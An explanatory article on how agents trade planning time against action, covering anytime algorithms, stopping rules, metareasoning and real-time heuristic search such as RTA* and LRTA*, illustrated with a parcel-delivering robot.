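# Planning while acting: how agents with limited time trade deliberation against action

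## Why can an agent not always finish planning before it acts?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how machines can work out a course of action before carrying it out. In its standard methods, a program computes a complete plan, and then a robot or another program executes it. This works well when the computation is quick or nothing important changes in the meantime. In other settings, an agent loses time while it computes, and it may have to start acting with an unfinished plan or no plan at all. Research on search algorithms, decision theory and the philosophy of action bears on how much an agent should think before it acts.

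### A robot with a parcel

Suppose a robot must carry a parcel from a loading dock to a laboratory at the far end of a large industrial site. *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) uses a similar example and is the source of most of the vocabulary here. An *agent* is anything that can interact with its environment. An *action* is something the agent does to change the environment or its own condition, such as driving to the next junction or opening a door. A *state* describes the relevant facts at one moment, such as where the robot is, whether it holds the parcel and which doors are open. The *goal* is a condition that a state can satisfy, here that the parcel is in the laboratory. *Deliberation* is the computation by which the agent chooses what to do.

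A *plan* is a sequence of actions that should lead from the current state to the goal. The simplest formal model has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A and a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking a possible action a in state s. A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ solves the problem if taking its actions in order from the current state leads to a state that satisfies the goal.

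Planners usually find such a sequence by *search*. The program works out where each possible action would lead from the current state, then where each further action would lead, until some sequence reaches the goal. It could search fifty junctions alone quickly, but if twenty doors, lifts and other items on the site can each be in one of two conditions, there are 50 × 2²⁰ states, more than 52 million. Planners therefore use a *heuristic*, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, to decide which sequences to extend first. The straight-line distance to the laboratory is a natural choice for the robot, but it ignores walls, so the search may spend a long time on a courtyard that is close to the laboratory but has no exit on that side.

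### The assumption that the world waits

Classical planning, the most studied form of planning, rests on several simplifying assumptions. According to the textbook by Ghallab and colleagues, these include that the agent can predict the result of every action, that time can be left out of the model, and that the state changes only when the agent acts. Under the last assumption, no door closes and no forklift moves while the robot computes, so a plan that fits the state at the start of the search still fits it at the end, however long the search took. The textbook treats these assumptions as approximations, acceptable where the errors they cause are rare and mild. Engineers can make them nearly true on a production line by removing most sources of variation, but this is much harder on a busy site.

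In a changing environment, a plan can become outdated before the agent finishes making it. If someone parks a forklift in a corridor during the search, the planner may return a route through that corridor because its description of the site is no longer accurate. The first steps of a plan are usually more reliable than the rest, which is one reason to plan part of the way, carry out a few steps, look again and plan further. Ghallab and colleagues call this loop a receding horizon.

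Options can also expire while the agent is still examining them. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) describes a traveller who can reach the airport by train or by taxi. Each option needs about five more minutes of planning, and both expire in six minutes. A planner that divides its time evenly finishes neither plan, but it can still succeed if it spends almost all of its time on one. A fixed deadline also limits how long an agent can plan. The slides for *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues) consider an agent with ten seconds to reach its goal. If it plans for t seconds, the plan must take less than 10 − t seconds to carry out. Searching longer may find a shorter plan, but it leaves less time to carry that plan out.

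Even without a deadline, the person waiting for the parcel cares when it arrives, regardless of how the robot split the time between planning and driving. Burns, Ruml and Do point out in *Heuristic Search When Time Matters* that giving equal weight to search time and plan duration minimizes the time from a goal's arrival to its achievement, which researchers call the *goal achievement time*. If an extra forty seconds of search shortens the drive by thirty seconds, the parcel arrives ten seconds later than it would have without that search.

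The delay is noticeable in robots that run on language models, which may write out a long chain of reasoning before each action. Huang, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *PACE* that planning one task can take minutes, during which the robot stands idle. In one configuration they tested in a simulated kitchen, reasoning took up more than 90 percent of the planning time.

### Four arrangements of planning and acting

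The order in which the robot thinks and moves can matter a lot, as in this example with invented figures. The robot drives at one metre per second. The short route to the laboratory is 700 metres long and passes a gate 120 metres from the dock, which closes three minutes after the robot receives its instructions. The other route is 1,000 metres long and leaves the dock in the opposite direction. The robot needs 90 seconds of search to complete any plan, and it doesn't know whether the corridor beyond the gate is free until that search ends.

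| Arrangement | Robot leaves after | Parcel arrives if the corridor is free | Parcel arrives if the corridor is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fully, then act | 90 s | 1,330 s | 1,090 s |
| Plan against the clock, then act | 90 s | 1,090 s | 1,090 s |
| Act on the first part of a plan while planning the rest | 0 s | 700 s | 1,180 s |
| React without planning | 0 s | 700 s | perhaps never |

A classical planner does not account for the time it spends planning. When the corridor is free, it returns the short route after 90 seconds, and the robot reaches the gate half a minute after it has closed. The robot then has to drive back and take the long route.

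*Situated temporal planning* corrects this mistake by treating the planner's own running time as part of the problem. The planner drops options that will expire before it can finish planning them. The robot would have to leave within 60 seconds to reach the gate in time, and no plan can be ready by then, so the planner works only on the long route. Any plan it returns can still be carried out when it is returned. But the agent may still miss its goal, because it cannot start moving until the whole plan is ready.

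*Concurrent planning and execution* lifts that restriction. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with situated planning, in which no action may start until the planner has produced the last action of the plan. In concurrent planning, each action has to wait only until the planner outputs that action. In the paper's examples, a self-driving car with a truck backing toward it should probably get out of the way now and plan the rest of its journey later, and a robot cook short of time may have to put the water on to boil before it knows how it will obtain all the ingredients.

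Moving early is a *commitment*, because later planning has to start from the result of an action the agent has already taken. If the corridor turns out to be blocked, the parcel robot has driven 90 metres down it and arrives 90 seconds later than if it had waited. If the corridor is free, the robot arrives 390 seconds earlier. Leaving at once therefore shortens the expected delivery time whenever the chance of a free corridor is above 90/480, or about 19 percent. This calculation assumes that the robot can turn round. If the gate locked behind it, a wrong guess could prevent the delivery altogether.

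Elboher and colleagues give a fuller example in which their traveller must now reach a certain terminal within 30 minutes. Planning the train journey takes eight minutes, but the train leaves in six, so an agent that must finish planning first can only take the taxi. The taxi works if planning takes four minutes rather than eight and paying the driver takes one minute rather than ten. Each has a probability of one half, so the chance of success is 0.25. An agent that may act early spends four minutes planning the taxi journey and takes the taxi if both conditions hold. Otherwise it boards the train and continues planning, with a 0.8 chance that the train stops at the right terminal. This raises its overall chance of success to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. Elboher and colleagues chose the figures to make the point, so the size of the gain means little outside the example, but the example does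 show that an agent can improve its prospects by boarding a train without knowing whether the journey will work.

An agent can eliminate the planning delay by following fixed rules that link what it senses to what it does, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Such rules can be enough if the designer has foreseen the conditions the agent will meet. A parcel robot that always drives to the neighbouring junction nearest the laboratory passes the gate in time. But if the corridor is blocked, the same rule may send the robot back and forth in front of the obstacle for ever.

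Coles and colleagues let the agent choose when to act, but in some settings it has less choice. Kiesel, Burns and Ruml use video games as test cases in *Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search*, and in these games the planner must return the next action within a strict time limit.

### Acting while planning, and planning while acting

In *Parallelizing Planning and Action of a Mobile Robot Based on Planning-Action Consistency*, Miura and Shirai (2001) distinguish two ways to overlap planning and movement, according to what the agent has to predict. In *acting while planning*, the agent predicts the outcome of its current planning and starts to move before the planning ends. The parcel robot does this if it heads north from the dock because every route it is still considering begins that way. In *planning while acting*, the agent predicts the outcome of its current action and starts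 to plan the next one before the action ends, as when the robot works out how to open the laboratory door while still crossing the yard.

Miura and Shirai simulated a robot that could reach its destination through a narrow gap or by a longer detour, but did not know at the start whether it would fit through the gap. Its planner gradually narrowed down the points from which it might measure the gap with a camera. Meanwhile, the robot made movements that brought it closer to every remaining point. If the points lay in opposite directions, no such movement existed and the robot stayed where it was. Over 100 trials at each of five settings, moving while still choosing a point saved between 10.9 and 16.5 percent of the time on average, compared with planning and moving in turn. Planning while acting saved at most 0.2 percent on average, because the robot prepared for many possible camera readings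 and only one of them occurred.

That poor result depends on how hard it was to foresee the next state. Huang and colleagues rely on planning while acting, and 66.8 percent of their system's reasoning time fell within periods when the robot was busy with the previous action. Their formulas show where the saving comes from. For three actions in strict alternation, the total time is the sum of all the thinking and all the acting. If the thinking for each action overlaps with the action before it, the total is

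think₁ + max(think₂, act₁) + max(think₃, act₂) + act₃.

If each step takes three seconds of thinking and four of acting, overlapping the two cuts the total from 21 seconds to 15. With ten seconds of thinking per step, the total falls only from 42 to 34, because at most four seconds of thinking can overlap with a four-second action. The formula also holds only if the agent can use what it worked out in advance, which Miura and Shirai's robot mostly could not do.

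### Origins

The idea that a rational agent may have to settle for less than the best choice predates planning software. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that economic theory assumed people had knowledge and computing power that they lack. He called choice within such limits *bounded rationality*. One form of it is *satisficing*, in which the agent sets a standard, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. A satisficing robot might accept any route that takes less than fifteen minutes. The philosopher John Pollock later objected that an agent should still give up a good-enough plan when it finds a better one.

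In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which maximizes expected utility while ignoring the time and effort of calculation, from "type II" rationality, which takes them into account. A type II robot searches for another second only if the expected improvement outweighs the harm of the delay. Estimating that improvement also takes time. Coles and colleagues note that the full problem of choosing which computations to do is harder to solve than the planning problem itself, and practical systems use approximate rules instead.

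Roboticists have interleaved planning and execution since Shakey, a mobile robot from around 1970, mainly because actions can go wrong and sensors can miss things. Planning also takes time, which is a separate problem. Elboher and colleagues isolate this problem by assuming that every action works as predicted, so the agent is uncertain only about how long its planning will take and how long the resulting plan will be.

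In the 1980s some researchers doubted that agents needed plans at all. One of them, David Chapman, had built a game-playing program called Pengi with Philip Agre. Matthew Ginsberg criticized a related idea, the "universal plan", which assigns an action in advance to every possible situation. With n yes-or-no sensors there are 2ⁿ situations, so such a table soon becomes too large to store. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that the structure of real tasks makes most differences between situations irrelevant. His program Blockhead copies a stack of lettered blocks. With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them using a circuit of 152 logic gates and a simple visual system that keeps track of a few marked spots. Chapman denied that Pengi was "reactive", because its visual system also kept this kind of memory.

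Blockhead answers the counting argument well but is a much weaker case against planning. Chapman himself called it a trivial system for a trivial problem, and he accepted that many tasks require plans. He had no hope for hybrids, because he thought planning took too much computation and reactive systems were too short-sighted for even a combination of the two to be useful. Later researchers have mostly built hybrids anyway, including the receding horizon, but his objection to the amount of computation planning takes has held up better than his rejection of hybrids.

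### Three problems that follow

An agent that can act on an unfinished plan has to divide its time between searching and acting, without knowing what it would find by searching longer. Its search may also never end. If orders keep arriving at the site for years, the robot's plans are never complete, and if it had to finish planning before acting, it would never leave the dock.

The remaining problem is that goal achievement time ranks only the robots that delivered their parcels. It gives no figure for a robot whose battery ran out fifty metres from the laboratory, or for one that never left the dock because it was still improving its route.

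## When should an agent stop improving a plan and act on it?

The parcel robot's planner needed 90 seconds to complete any plan. Stopping it after 60 would have wasted a minute and left the robot with no route. Choosing when to stop is more useful if the planner finds a rough route within a second or two and then keeps shortening it. Each further second of search then improves the route a little but delays the start.

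### Algorithms that an agent can interrupt

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) uses the term *anytime algorithm* for a program that has some answer whenever it is stopped, and whose answers tend to improve in a regular way the longer it runs. The program can also be suspended and resumed with almost no overhead. The paper's example is a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt from camera images and respond to each one before it reaches the end of the belt. Someone hidden behind a partition places the objects at irregular intervals, so several may arrive together, and the belt may speed up. The robot classifies an object more reliably the longer it analyses the image. A classifier that always takes four seconds is useless when the robot has three, and can't use the extra time when it has ten. An anytime classifier can use whatever time is available,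 and the robot can divide that time among several objects by suspending work on one and resuming it later.

Some programs can produce better results with more time but need to know in advance how much time they have. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, calls these *contract algorithms* and contrasts them with *interruptible algorithms*, which the agent can stop without notice. A contract planner given 20 seconds might spend the first 12 mapping the whole site, so an agent that interrupts it after 10 may get no plan.

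Contract algorithms are easier to write than interruptible ones. A programmer can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly, for longer each time (for example one second, then two, four and eight), and keeping the last finished answer. If the agent interrupts just before the eight-second run ends, almost 15 seconds have passed and the best answer comes from the four-second run. In the worst case, the agent takes four times as long to reach a given quality as it would have if it had known the stopping time. Zilberstein reports a slowdown by a factor of only about two in a program that diagnoses faulty equipment.

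### The stopping rule

To decide when to stop, an agent needs to know how fast its answers are likely to improve. A *performance profile* describes the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of computing time. Engineers usually build one by running the algorithm on many sample problems. In many profiles, quality improves quickly at first and more slowly later. For example, the planner in Zilberstein's simulated navigation robot needed roughly 30 percent of a standard search's time to find routes about 10 percent longer than the best one.

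The agent also needs to know what delay costs. *Time-dependent utility*, written U(q, t), is the value of acting at time t on an answer of quality q. Often it splits into the value of the answer and the cost of the time:

U(q, t) = V(q) − C(t).

The split does not always work. A short route through the gate becomes worthless when the gate closes, so its value depends on the time as well as on its quality.

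Where the split does work, the stopping rule follows from comparing two small quantities. Let V(t) be the expected value of the plan after t seconds of computing. Another interval Δt adds V(t + Δt) − V(t) to the plan's value and costs C(t + Δt) − C(t). The agent should continue as long as the gain is larger than the cost. As the interval shrinks, the best stopping time t* becomes the point where the two rates are equal:

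V′(t*) = C′(t*).

Zilberstein proved that this rule is optimal if the plan's value rises at a rate that never increases and the loss from delay grows at a rate that never decreases. Under those conditions, once another second of planning would add less value than the delay would take away, the same is true of every later second.

Dean and Boddy gave a stopping rule for an agent that cares only about how soon it reaches its goal. The agent minimizes t + r(t), where r(t) is the time needed to carry out the plan found after t seconds of search. It stops searching when another second of search would shorten the plan's execution by less than a second.

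The rule is easy to apply to a simple invented profile. Suppose a perfect route is worth 100 points, the planner approaches it with diminishing returns, and every second of delay costs c points:

U(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) − ct.

The plan's value rises at 10e^(−t/10) points per second. Setting this rate equal to c gives t* = 10 ln(10/c) if c is less than 10.

| Cost per second, c | Best stopping time | Value of the plan | Cost of the delay | Utility |
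|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 s | 90 | 23.0 | 67.0 |
| 2 | 16.1 s | 80 | 32.2 | 47.8 |
| 5 | 6.9 s | 50 | 34.7 | 15.3 |
| 10 or more | 0 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner never improves its route by more than ten points per second, so if each second of delay loses ten points or more, the robot should leave at once with whatever default it has. If delay loses no points, there is no best stopping time.

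The peak is fairly flat. With c = 2, stopping four seconds too early or too late loses less than two of the 47.8 points, so the robot does not need to find the exact best moment to stop.

Now suppose the robot can drive in a useful direction while it plans, so that each second of delay reduces utility by one point instead of two. The best stopping time rises from 16.1 to 23.0 seconds, and utility rises by 19.2 points. The movement itself accounts for 16.1 of those points, and the longer search adds only 3.1. An agent that can make progress while it thinks should therefore usually think for longer, as long as its movement does not rule out the better routes.

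The same comparison of rates can divide time between two computations. Zilberstein considers two algorithms with profiles 1 − e^(−λ₁t) and 1 − e^(−λ₂t), whose qualities are added together. The total is highest when a little more time would improve either one by the same amount. If a robot has 20 seconds for vision and planning, with λ = 0.2 for vision and 0.1 for planning, it should spend about nine seconds on vision and eleven on planning. The slower algorithm gets more time because the faster one's gains shrink sooner.

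### The value of a computation

The stopping rule is a special case of a more general idea, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in their work on metareasoning. They treated a computation as something an agent can choose to do, like any other action. The *value of computation* is the expected utility of acting after the computation minus the expected utility of acting now. Zilberstein writes it as

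VOC = E[U(t + Δt)] − E[U(t)],

where E stands for the expected value and U already includes the cost of delay. The agent should continue while this value is positive.

A computation is worth nothing unless it could change what the agent does. Conitzer and Sandholm illustrate this in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* with an example about physical tests, which they treat in the same way as computations. A robot can dig at one site or not dig at all. Site A has a 1/8 chance of containing gold worth 5, site B a 1/2 chance of silver worth 3, and site C a 1/2 chance of copper worth 2. Digging where there is no metal earns 0, and not digging earns 1. Without any tests, the robot should dig at B, for an expected value of 1.5.

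The robot has five units of time for tests. Testing for silver takes three units, and testing for gold or copper takes two each. The best policy is to test for silver first. If there is silver, a test for copper has no value, because the robot would dig for the silver anyway. A test for gold could still change its decision, since a positive result raises the expected value of site A to 3.33. If there is no silver, the robot should use its remaining time to test for copper. Using the example's figures, this policy has an expected value of about 2.28.

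To compute the exact value of a computation, the agent would have to consider every later decision about whether to continue. Many systems instead look only one step ahead and check whether the next computation will improve the plan by more than the time it uses is worth. This *myopic* rule can stop too early. Suppose the next three seconds of search will not improve the route, the fourth will improve it by 30 points, and each second of delay subtracts two points. The next second has a net value of −2, so a myopic agent stops, even though searching for all four seconds would gain 30 − 8 = 22 points.

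Flat stretches like this occur in practice. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many algorithms have a setup phase in which nothing improves. They also describe programs that shorten a delivery tour with small changes of one type until none helps, then switch to a more complicated type and make progress again.

*Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) gives two conditions under which an agent can decide when to stop by looking only one step ahead. Once the expected gain from the next step has fallen to zero or below, it must stay there at every later time and every higher plan quality. The agent must also be able to evaluate the gain in negligible time.

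### Monitoring an uncertain search

A performance profile is an average, and a particular search may go much better or worse. An agent can choose its stopping time in advance by maximizing expected utility, which Hansen and Zilberstein call *fixed allocation*, or it can check the planner's progress during the search and revise its stopping time.

Monitoring a planner's progress sometimes gains little over fixing the planning time in advance. Suppose the quality of the parcel robot's plan after t seconds follows either 100(1 − e^(−t/5)) or 100(1 − e^(−t/20)), with equal probability, and each second of delay subtracts two points. The best fixed allocation is about 13.2 seconds, with an expected utility of 44.2. An agent that knew from the start which curve applied would stop after 11.5 seconds on the fast one and 18.3 on the slow one, averaging 45.2. Even perfect monitoring could add only about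 one point here, because both curves are smooth and utility changes little near its peak. Monitoring can help more if the planner progresses in jumps, or if the penalty for delay rises steeply.

Hansen and Zilberstein replaced the ordinary profile with a *dynamic performance profile*. It gives the probability of reaching quality q′ after another interval Δt when the current answer has quality q. They could then compute the best decision for every combination of quality and time by working backward from the last time step. The value of being at quality q at time t is the larger of two numbers:

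- U(q, t), if the agent stops;
- Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) V(q′, t + Δt), if it continues, where the sum runs over all possible next qualities.

Because the value of continuing includes all later decisions, this method keeps planning through a period without improvement if a later improvement is worth the wait. The computation grows with the square of the number of quality levels and in proportion to the number of time steps. With 20 levels and 100 steps, it takes on the order of 40,000 elementary operations. A designer can run the calculation in advance, so the agent only has to look up the decision in a table.

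Checking progress can itself take substantial time, so Hansen and Zilberstein extended the method to choose how long the planner should run before the next check, and whether to make that check at all. The resulting policy can range from constant monitoring to none.

Both versions assume that the agent can measure the plan's current quality and predict further progress from that alone. Measuring quality is often difficult. The shortest possible delivery tour may be 100 kilometres in one problem and 250 in another, so the length of the current tour does not show how close it is to the best. Programs often compare that length with a lower bound that they can compute quickly.

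The profile also has to fit the problem at hand. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, note that building a profile often means solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, and that a designer has to repeat the work after changing the algorithm. Instead of using a profile, their program recorded the quality of its current answer about every tenth of a second, fitted a simple curve to the record so far and extended the curve to predict later quality. A one-step version stopped as soon as the next predicted point was no better than acting now, while a lookahead version stopped only if no later point on the curve was better.

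The experiments compared these methods with one-step and lookahead methods from Hansen and Zilberstein that relied on profiles built in advance. Some tests used a well-known algorithm for shortening a tour of many cities, where lower losses are better. Others used a simulated robot whose planner gradually found safer paths around obstacles, where higher utilities are better. Each figure is an average over 50 problem instances unless otherwise noted.

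| Test | Lookahead, prediction during the run | Lookahead, advance profile | One step, prediction during the run | One step, advance profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-city tour, utility lost | 1.14% | 1.81% | 14.34% | 33.83% |
| 90-city tour, utility lost | 1.39% | 3.65% | 37.43% | 55.58% |
| Office map, utility | 88.43 | 79.12 | 85.60 | 44.12 |
| First mine map, utility | 87.90 | 56.02 | 86.72 | 52.91 |
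| Second mine map, utility | 86.74 | 70.83 | 84.62 | 65.76 |

On the tours, looking ahead mattered far more than the source of the prediction. Even the better one-step method lost at least 14 percent of the utility, while both lookahead methods lost less than 4 percent. On the robot maps, where the planner's improvement did slow steadily, the one-step method with predictions made during the run came within about three points of lookahead. This agrees with the theory that one step is enough when returns keep diminishing.

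The advance profiles did badly on the maps because the planner's progress varied with the robot's starting position. Predicting during the run also gave better results on factory scheduling and on assigning facilities to locations, though by smaller margins. On a scheduling problem with 20 jobs, for example, predicting during the run with lookahead gave a utility of 119.19, against 115.64 for the advance profiles. Svegliato and colleagues also ran their lookahead method on a real robot, which drove dangerously between boxes when the penalty for taking time was high and went around them when it was low.

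These results are good evidence that an agent can judge a search by its recent progress. But Svegliato and colleagues chose how much to reward quality and penalize time so that neither stopping at once nor running to the end would be best, and an agent in ordinary use may face easier decisions. Their curves also flatten in the long run by design, so they cannot predict that a planner will start improving again after a long plateau.

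### Planning time when the agent also learns

An agent that makes many decisions has to choose how much planning to do for each. Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020), in *Think Neither Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, studied this choice in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour through trial and error. They used a variant of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Before each move, their program simulated possible continuations, called traces. It used the results to choose a move and to train a neural network that guided later planning.

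Each task had a fixed total computing time, while the number of traces per move varied. More traces should lead to better moves and better training examples, but leave time for fewer of both. The program did best with 8 traces per move when it had 500 seconds to learn to balance a pole on a cart. It did best with 32 when it had 150 minutes to learn to drive a weak car up a hill, and also when it had 270 minutes to learn to steer a car to a ball. On all three tasks, it did worse with either fewer or more traces.

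In the steering task, the program completed 750 practice episodes with 16 traces per move, 332 with 32 and 93 with 128. With 16 traces, the network became confident too early in a worse way of driving. With 128, it seemed to learn much as it did with 32, but it ran out of time.

The experiment is early evidence for an intermediate amount of planning, but the evidence is not strong because each setting had only three runs. The simulators also waited while the program planned, so nothing went out of date. The only drawback of planning was lost practice, rather than the delay that the parcel robot faced.

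### Deciding how long to decide

Every method so far requires some computation to decide whether to stop planning. That computation also takes time, so the agent could first decide how long to spend on it, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. An agent that tried to settle all these questions first would never begin to plan.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) formalizes the problem for agents whose actions have uncertain results, such as a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. In the model, a state includes both the condition of the world and the exact internal condition of the planning program. At each step, the agent can either take the program's current recommended action or let the program run one more instruction while the world continues to change. Deciding when to think is therefore a planning problem of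 the same general kind as the original.

They proved that solving this larger problem takes at most polynomially more time than running the planner on the original one. This result is of little practical help to the agent, even though polynomial growth is usually considered manageable, because the construction in the proof runs the planner to the end and records every condition it passes through. By then the agent has a finished plan and no longer needs to know when it should have stopped planning. The agent cannot normally predict these conditions without running the planner. Even a polynomial increase matters when time is short, because the agent must divide its time between planning and metareasoning. Lin and colleagues concluded that optimal metareasoning is impractical in general.

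Conitzer and Sandholm found that even much simpler versions of the problem can be hard. In one of their examples, a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and must send out delivery trucks in three cities at 5 a.m. A computer can improve the routes in each city, and the company knows exactly how much money any amount of computing will save. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city, so an extra hour can change the whole schedule from the start.

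Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general version of this problem is *NP-complete*. No known method solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. They represent an item with weight w and value v as an algorithm that yields nothing for its first w steps, then improves by one point per step until it has gained v. Choosing which algorithms to run is then as hard as solving the knapsack problem.

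Those flat beginnings make the problem difficult. If returns diminish from the start, the company can give each slice of computing time to the city where it saves the most. Dean and Boddy's conveyor robot divides its time in essentially this way.

The digging robot has a different problem because it does not know how its tests will turn out. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing the best first test is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even if the agent can test each option only once and every option is worth −1, 0 or 1. They also studied an agent that chooses tests to find out which state the world is in. Its problem is *PSPACE-hard* in general, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

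These theorems show that no fast method can find the best schedule in every case, unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. A robot with only three things to think about might still find the best schedule without trouble, or a nearly perfect one quickly.

### Cheap rules in place of perfect ones

Practical systems end the regress by applying a fixed rule that takes little computation, without reasoning about the rule itself. Dean and Boddy leave the time for scheduling out of their calculations, which is reasonable if the robot deals with only a few objects. Hansen and Zilberstein do the most demanding computation at the design stage. The program by Svegliato and colleagues fits a curve with three adjustable numbers.

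Lin and colleagues assume that the agent will think for one more step and then never again. This is another form of the myopic assumption, and it can miss the benefit of a longer search. But the agent reapplies the rule at every step, so it can keep thinking as long as each new step appears worthwhile. To estimate the gain from another step, they use a planner that keeps upper and lower bounds on the cost of reaching the goal and narrows them as it runs. In their tests on several artificial problems, the approach worked best where good metareasoning could help most.

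The flat peak in the earlier example helps explain why a rough rule can be enough. Each second of delay loses two points, so a more accurate rule that took an extra second to compute would lose more than it gained. Near a deadline, small timing errors are no longer harmless, because a second too many can make the whole plan worthless.

Stopping at the right moment cannot make up for time the search has already spent badly. Ruml and Do argue in *Best-first Utility-guided Search* that an ordinary anytime planner ignores how much its user values time. It may produce a series of slightly better routes when the user would have accepted the first, or work toward a poor route when the user would have waited for a good one.

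Their program BUGSY uses the trade-off to guide the search itself. The user states how much computing time a given improvement in the route is worth. For each unfinished route, BUGSY estimates the cost of the complete route it could lead to and the search time needed to find it. It extends the unfinished route with the best combination of the two and returns the first complete route it selects.

Ruml and Do tested BUGSY on large grids with obstacles against two anytime planners. They gave the anytime planners an unrealistic advantage by choosing the best stopping time for each after seeing the results. On one set of 20 grids, where 50 milliseconds of computing counted as much as one step of the route, BUGSY scored 97 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the anytime planners scored 54 and 25. On another set, one of the anytime planners did slightly better than BUGSY when the quality of the route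 mattered much more than time.

BUGSY still returns only complete routes, so a robot that relies on it cannot leave the dock until the search has reached the laboratory.

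## How does an agent choose a move before its search has reached the goal?

A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and plays a move long before it can know how the game will end. In the late 1980s the computer scientist Richard Korf applied the same approach to problems with a single agent, such as finding a route or solving a sliding-tile puzzle. In *real-time heuristic search*, the agent has a fixed amount of time to choose each action, however far away the goal is. Most of these algorithms repeat four steps:

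1. Search a small region around the current state until the time runs out.
2. Pick the most promising state on the edge of that region.
3. Raise the heuristic values of states in the region to reflect what the search found.
4. Take one or more steps toward the chosen state, then start again.

The usual measure of promise for a state on the edge of the search is f = g + h, where g is the cost of reaching it from the current state and h is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from there to the goal. A robot can run the next search while it carries out the current action, so the action's duration sets the time limit for that search.

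### RTA* and LRTA*

The standard algorithm for finding shortest routes is A*, which always extends the route with the lowest f. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, the first complete route A* selects is a shortest one. But A* has to search all the way to the goal before the agent can move. *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Korf, 1988) describes Real-Time A* (RTA*), a version for agents that cannot wait that long. RTA* looks a fixed number of steps ahead, moves to the neighbouring state that leads to the lowest f, and repeats.

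Before the agent leaves a state, RTA* stores the second-best f among the state's neighbours as the state's new value. The agent is taking the best option, so it would return only to try the next best.

Korf tested RTA* on sliding-tile puzzles. With 15 tiles, the program looked 22 moves ahead, examined about 2,600 positions per move and needed 106 moves on average, twice the minimum. With 24 tiles, it looked 25 moves ahead and found solutions of about 400 moves, perhaps four times the minimum. No one had previously reported solving the 24-tile puzzle with heuristic search.

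The second-best value suits a single trip, but it can be too high for an agent that later starts from somewhere else. Korf therefore proposed a second algorithm, Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), which stores the best value instead. If an agent repeats the trip from randomly chosen starting points, breaks ties at random and begins with a heuristic that never overestimates, its stored values converge to the true distances along every shortest route.

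### Escaping a blind alley

The stored values get the agent out of places where the heuristic is misleading. In the small map below, the parcel robot starts in cell C, and the number in each cell is what its distance from the laboratory would be without walls. Walls separate the two rows everywhere except between C and D and between G and the laboratory. Another wall stands between A and the laboratory, so B and A form a dead end.

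| D: 4 | E: 3 | F: 2 | G: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: 3 | B: 2 | A: 1 | Laboratory: 0 |

Suppose the robot uses LRTA* and looks one step ahead. From C, going through B appears to cost 1 + 2 = 3 and going through D appears to cost 1 + 4 = 5, so the robot enters the alley and drives to A. There its only neighbour is B, so it raises the value of A from 1 to 1 + 2 = 3 and turns back. If it breaks ties in favour of the deeper cell, it goes in and out several times:

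| Moves made | Robot's cell | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | C | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

After ten moves, the values of all four cells equal their true distances from the laboratory. B now looks worse than D, so the robot leaves and reaches the laboratory after 15 moves in total. The shortest route from C takes five moves, and RTA* takes nine because A has no second neighbour and so gets an infinite value when the robot leaves it.

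An agent takes longer to escape a larger trap. *Real-time Cost-algebraic Heuristic Search* (Thomas and Ruml, 2025) describes an agent that moves between two cells with estimates of zero, next to an exit with an estimate of k. If the agent looks one step ahead, it may have to raise the estimate of its starting cell k/2 times before the exit looks better. Researchers call this repeated revisiting *scrubbing*.

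An agent can learn faster by updating the value of every state it has searched. Sven Koenig and Xiaoxun Sun's algorithm LSS-LRTA* (Local Search Space Learning Real-Time A*) runs A* from the current state for a limited number of expansions. Expanding a state means finding every state that one action can reach from it. LSS-LRTA* then uses the values at the edge of the searched region to update every state inside it. Each state's new value is the lowest sum, over the available actions, of the action's cost and the value of the state it leads to.

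With three expansions, the robot at C searches C, B and A and finds that D is the only way out. It raises their values to 5, 6 and 7 at once and drives straight to D without entering the alley.

In *Comparing Real-Time and Incremental Heuristic Search for Real-Time Situated Agents*, Koenig and Sun (2009) compared LSS-LRTA* with D* Lite, which repairs its earlier route when the agent discovers new obstacles. They found that LSS-LRTA* could outperform D* Lite when time was short or when the heuristic was generally not misleading.

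### When the agent is sure to arrive

Korf proved that an agent using RTA* is certain to reach its goal, even though it looks only a short way ahead. If the agent circled forever within some set of states, it would have to raise the lowest value in the set each time round in order to move on, so all the values would grow without limit. Eventually a state outside the set would look better, and the agent would leave.

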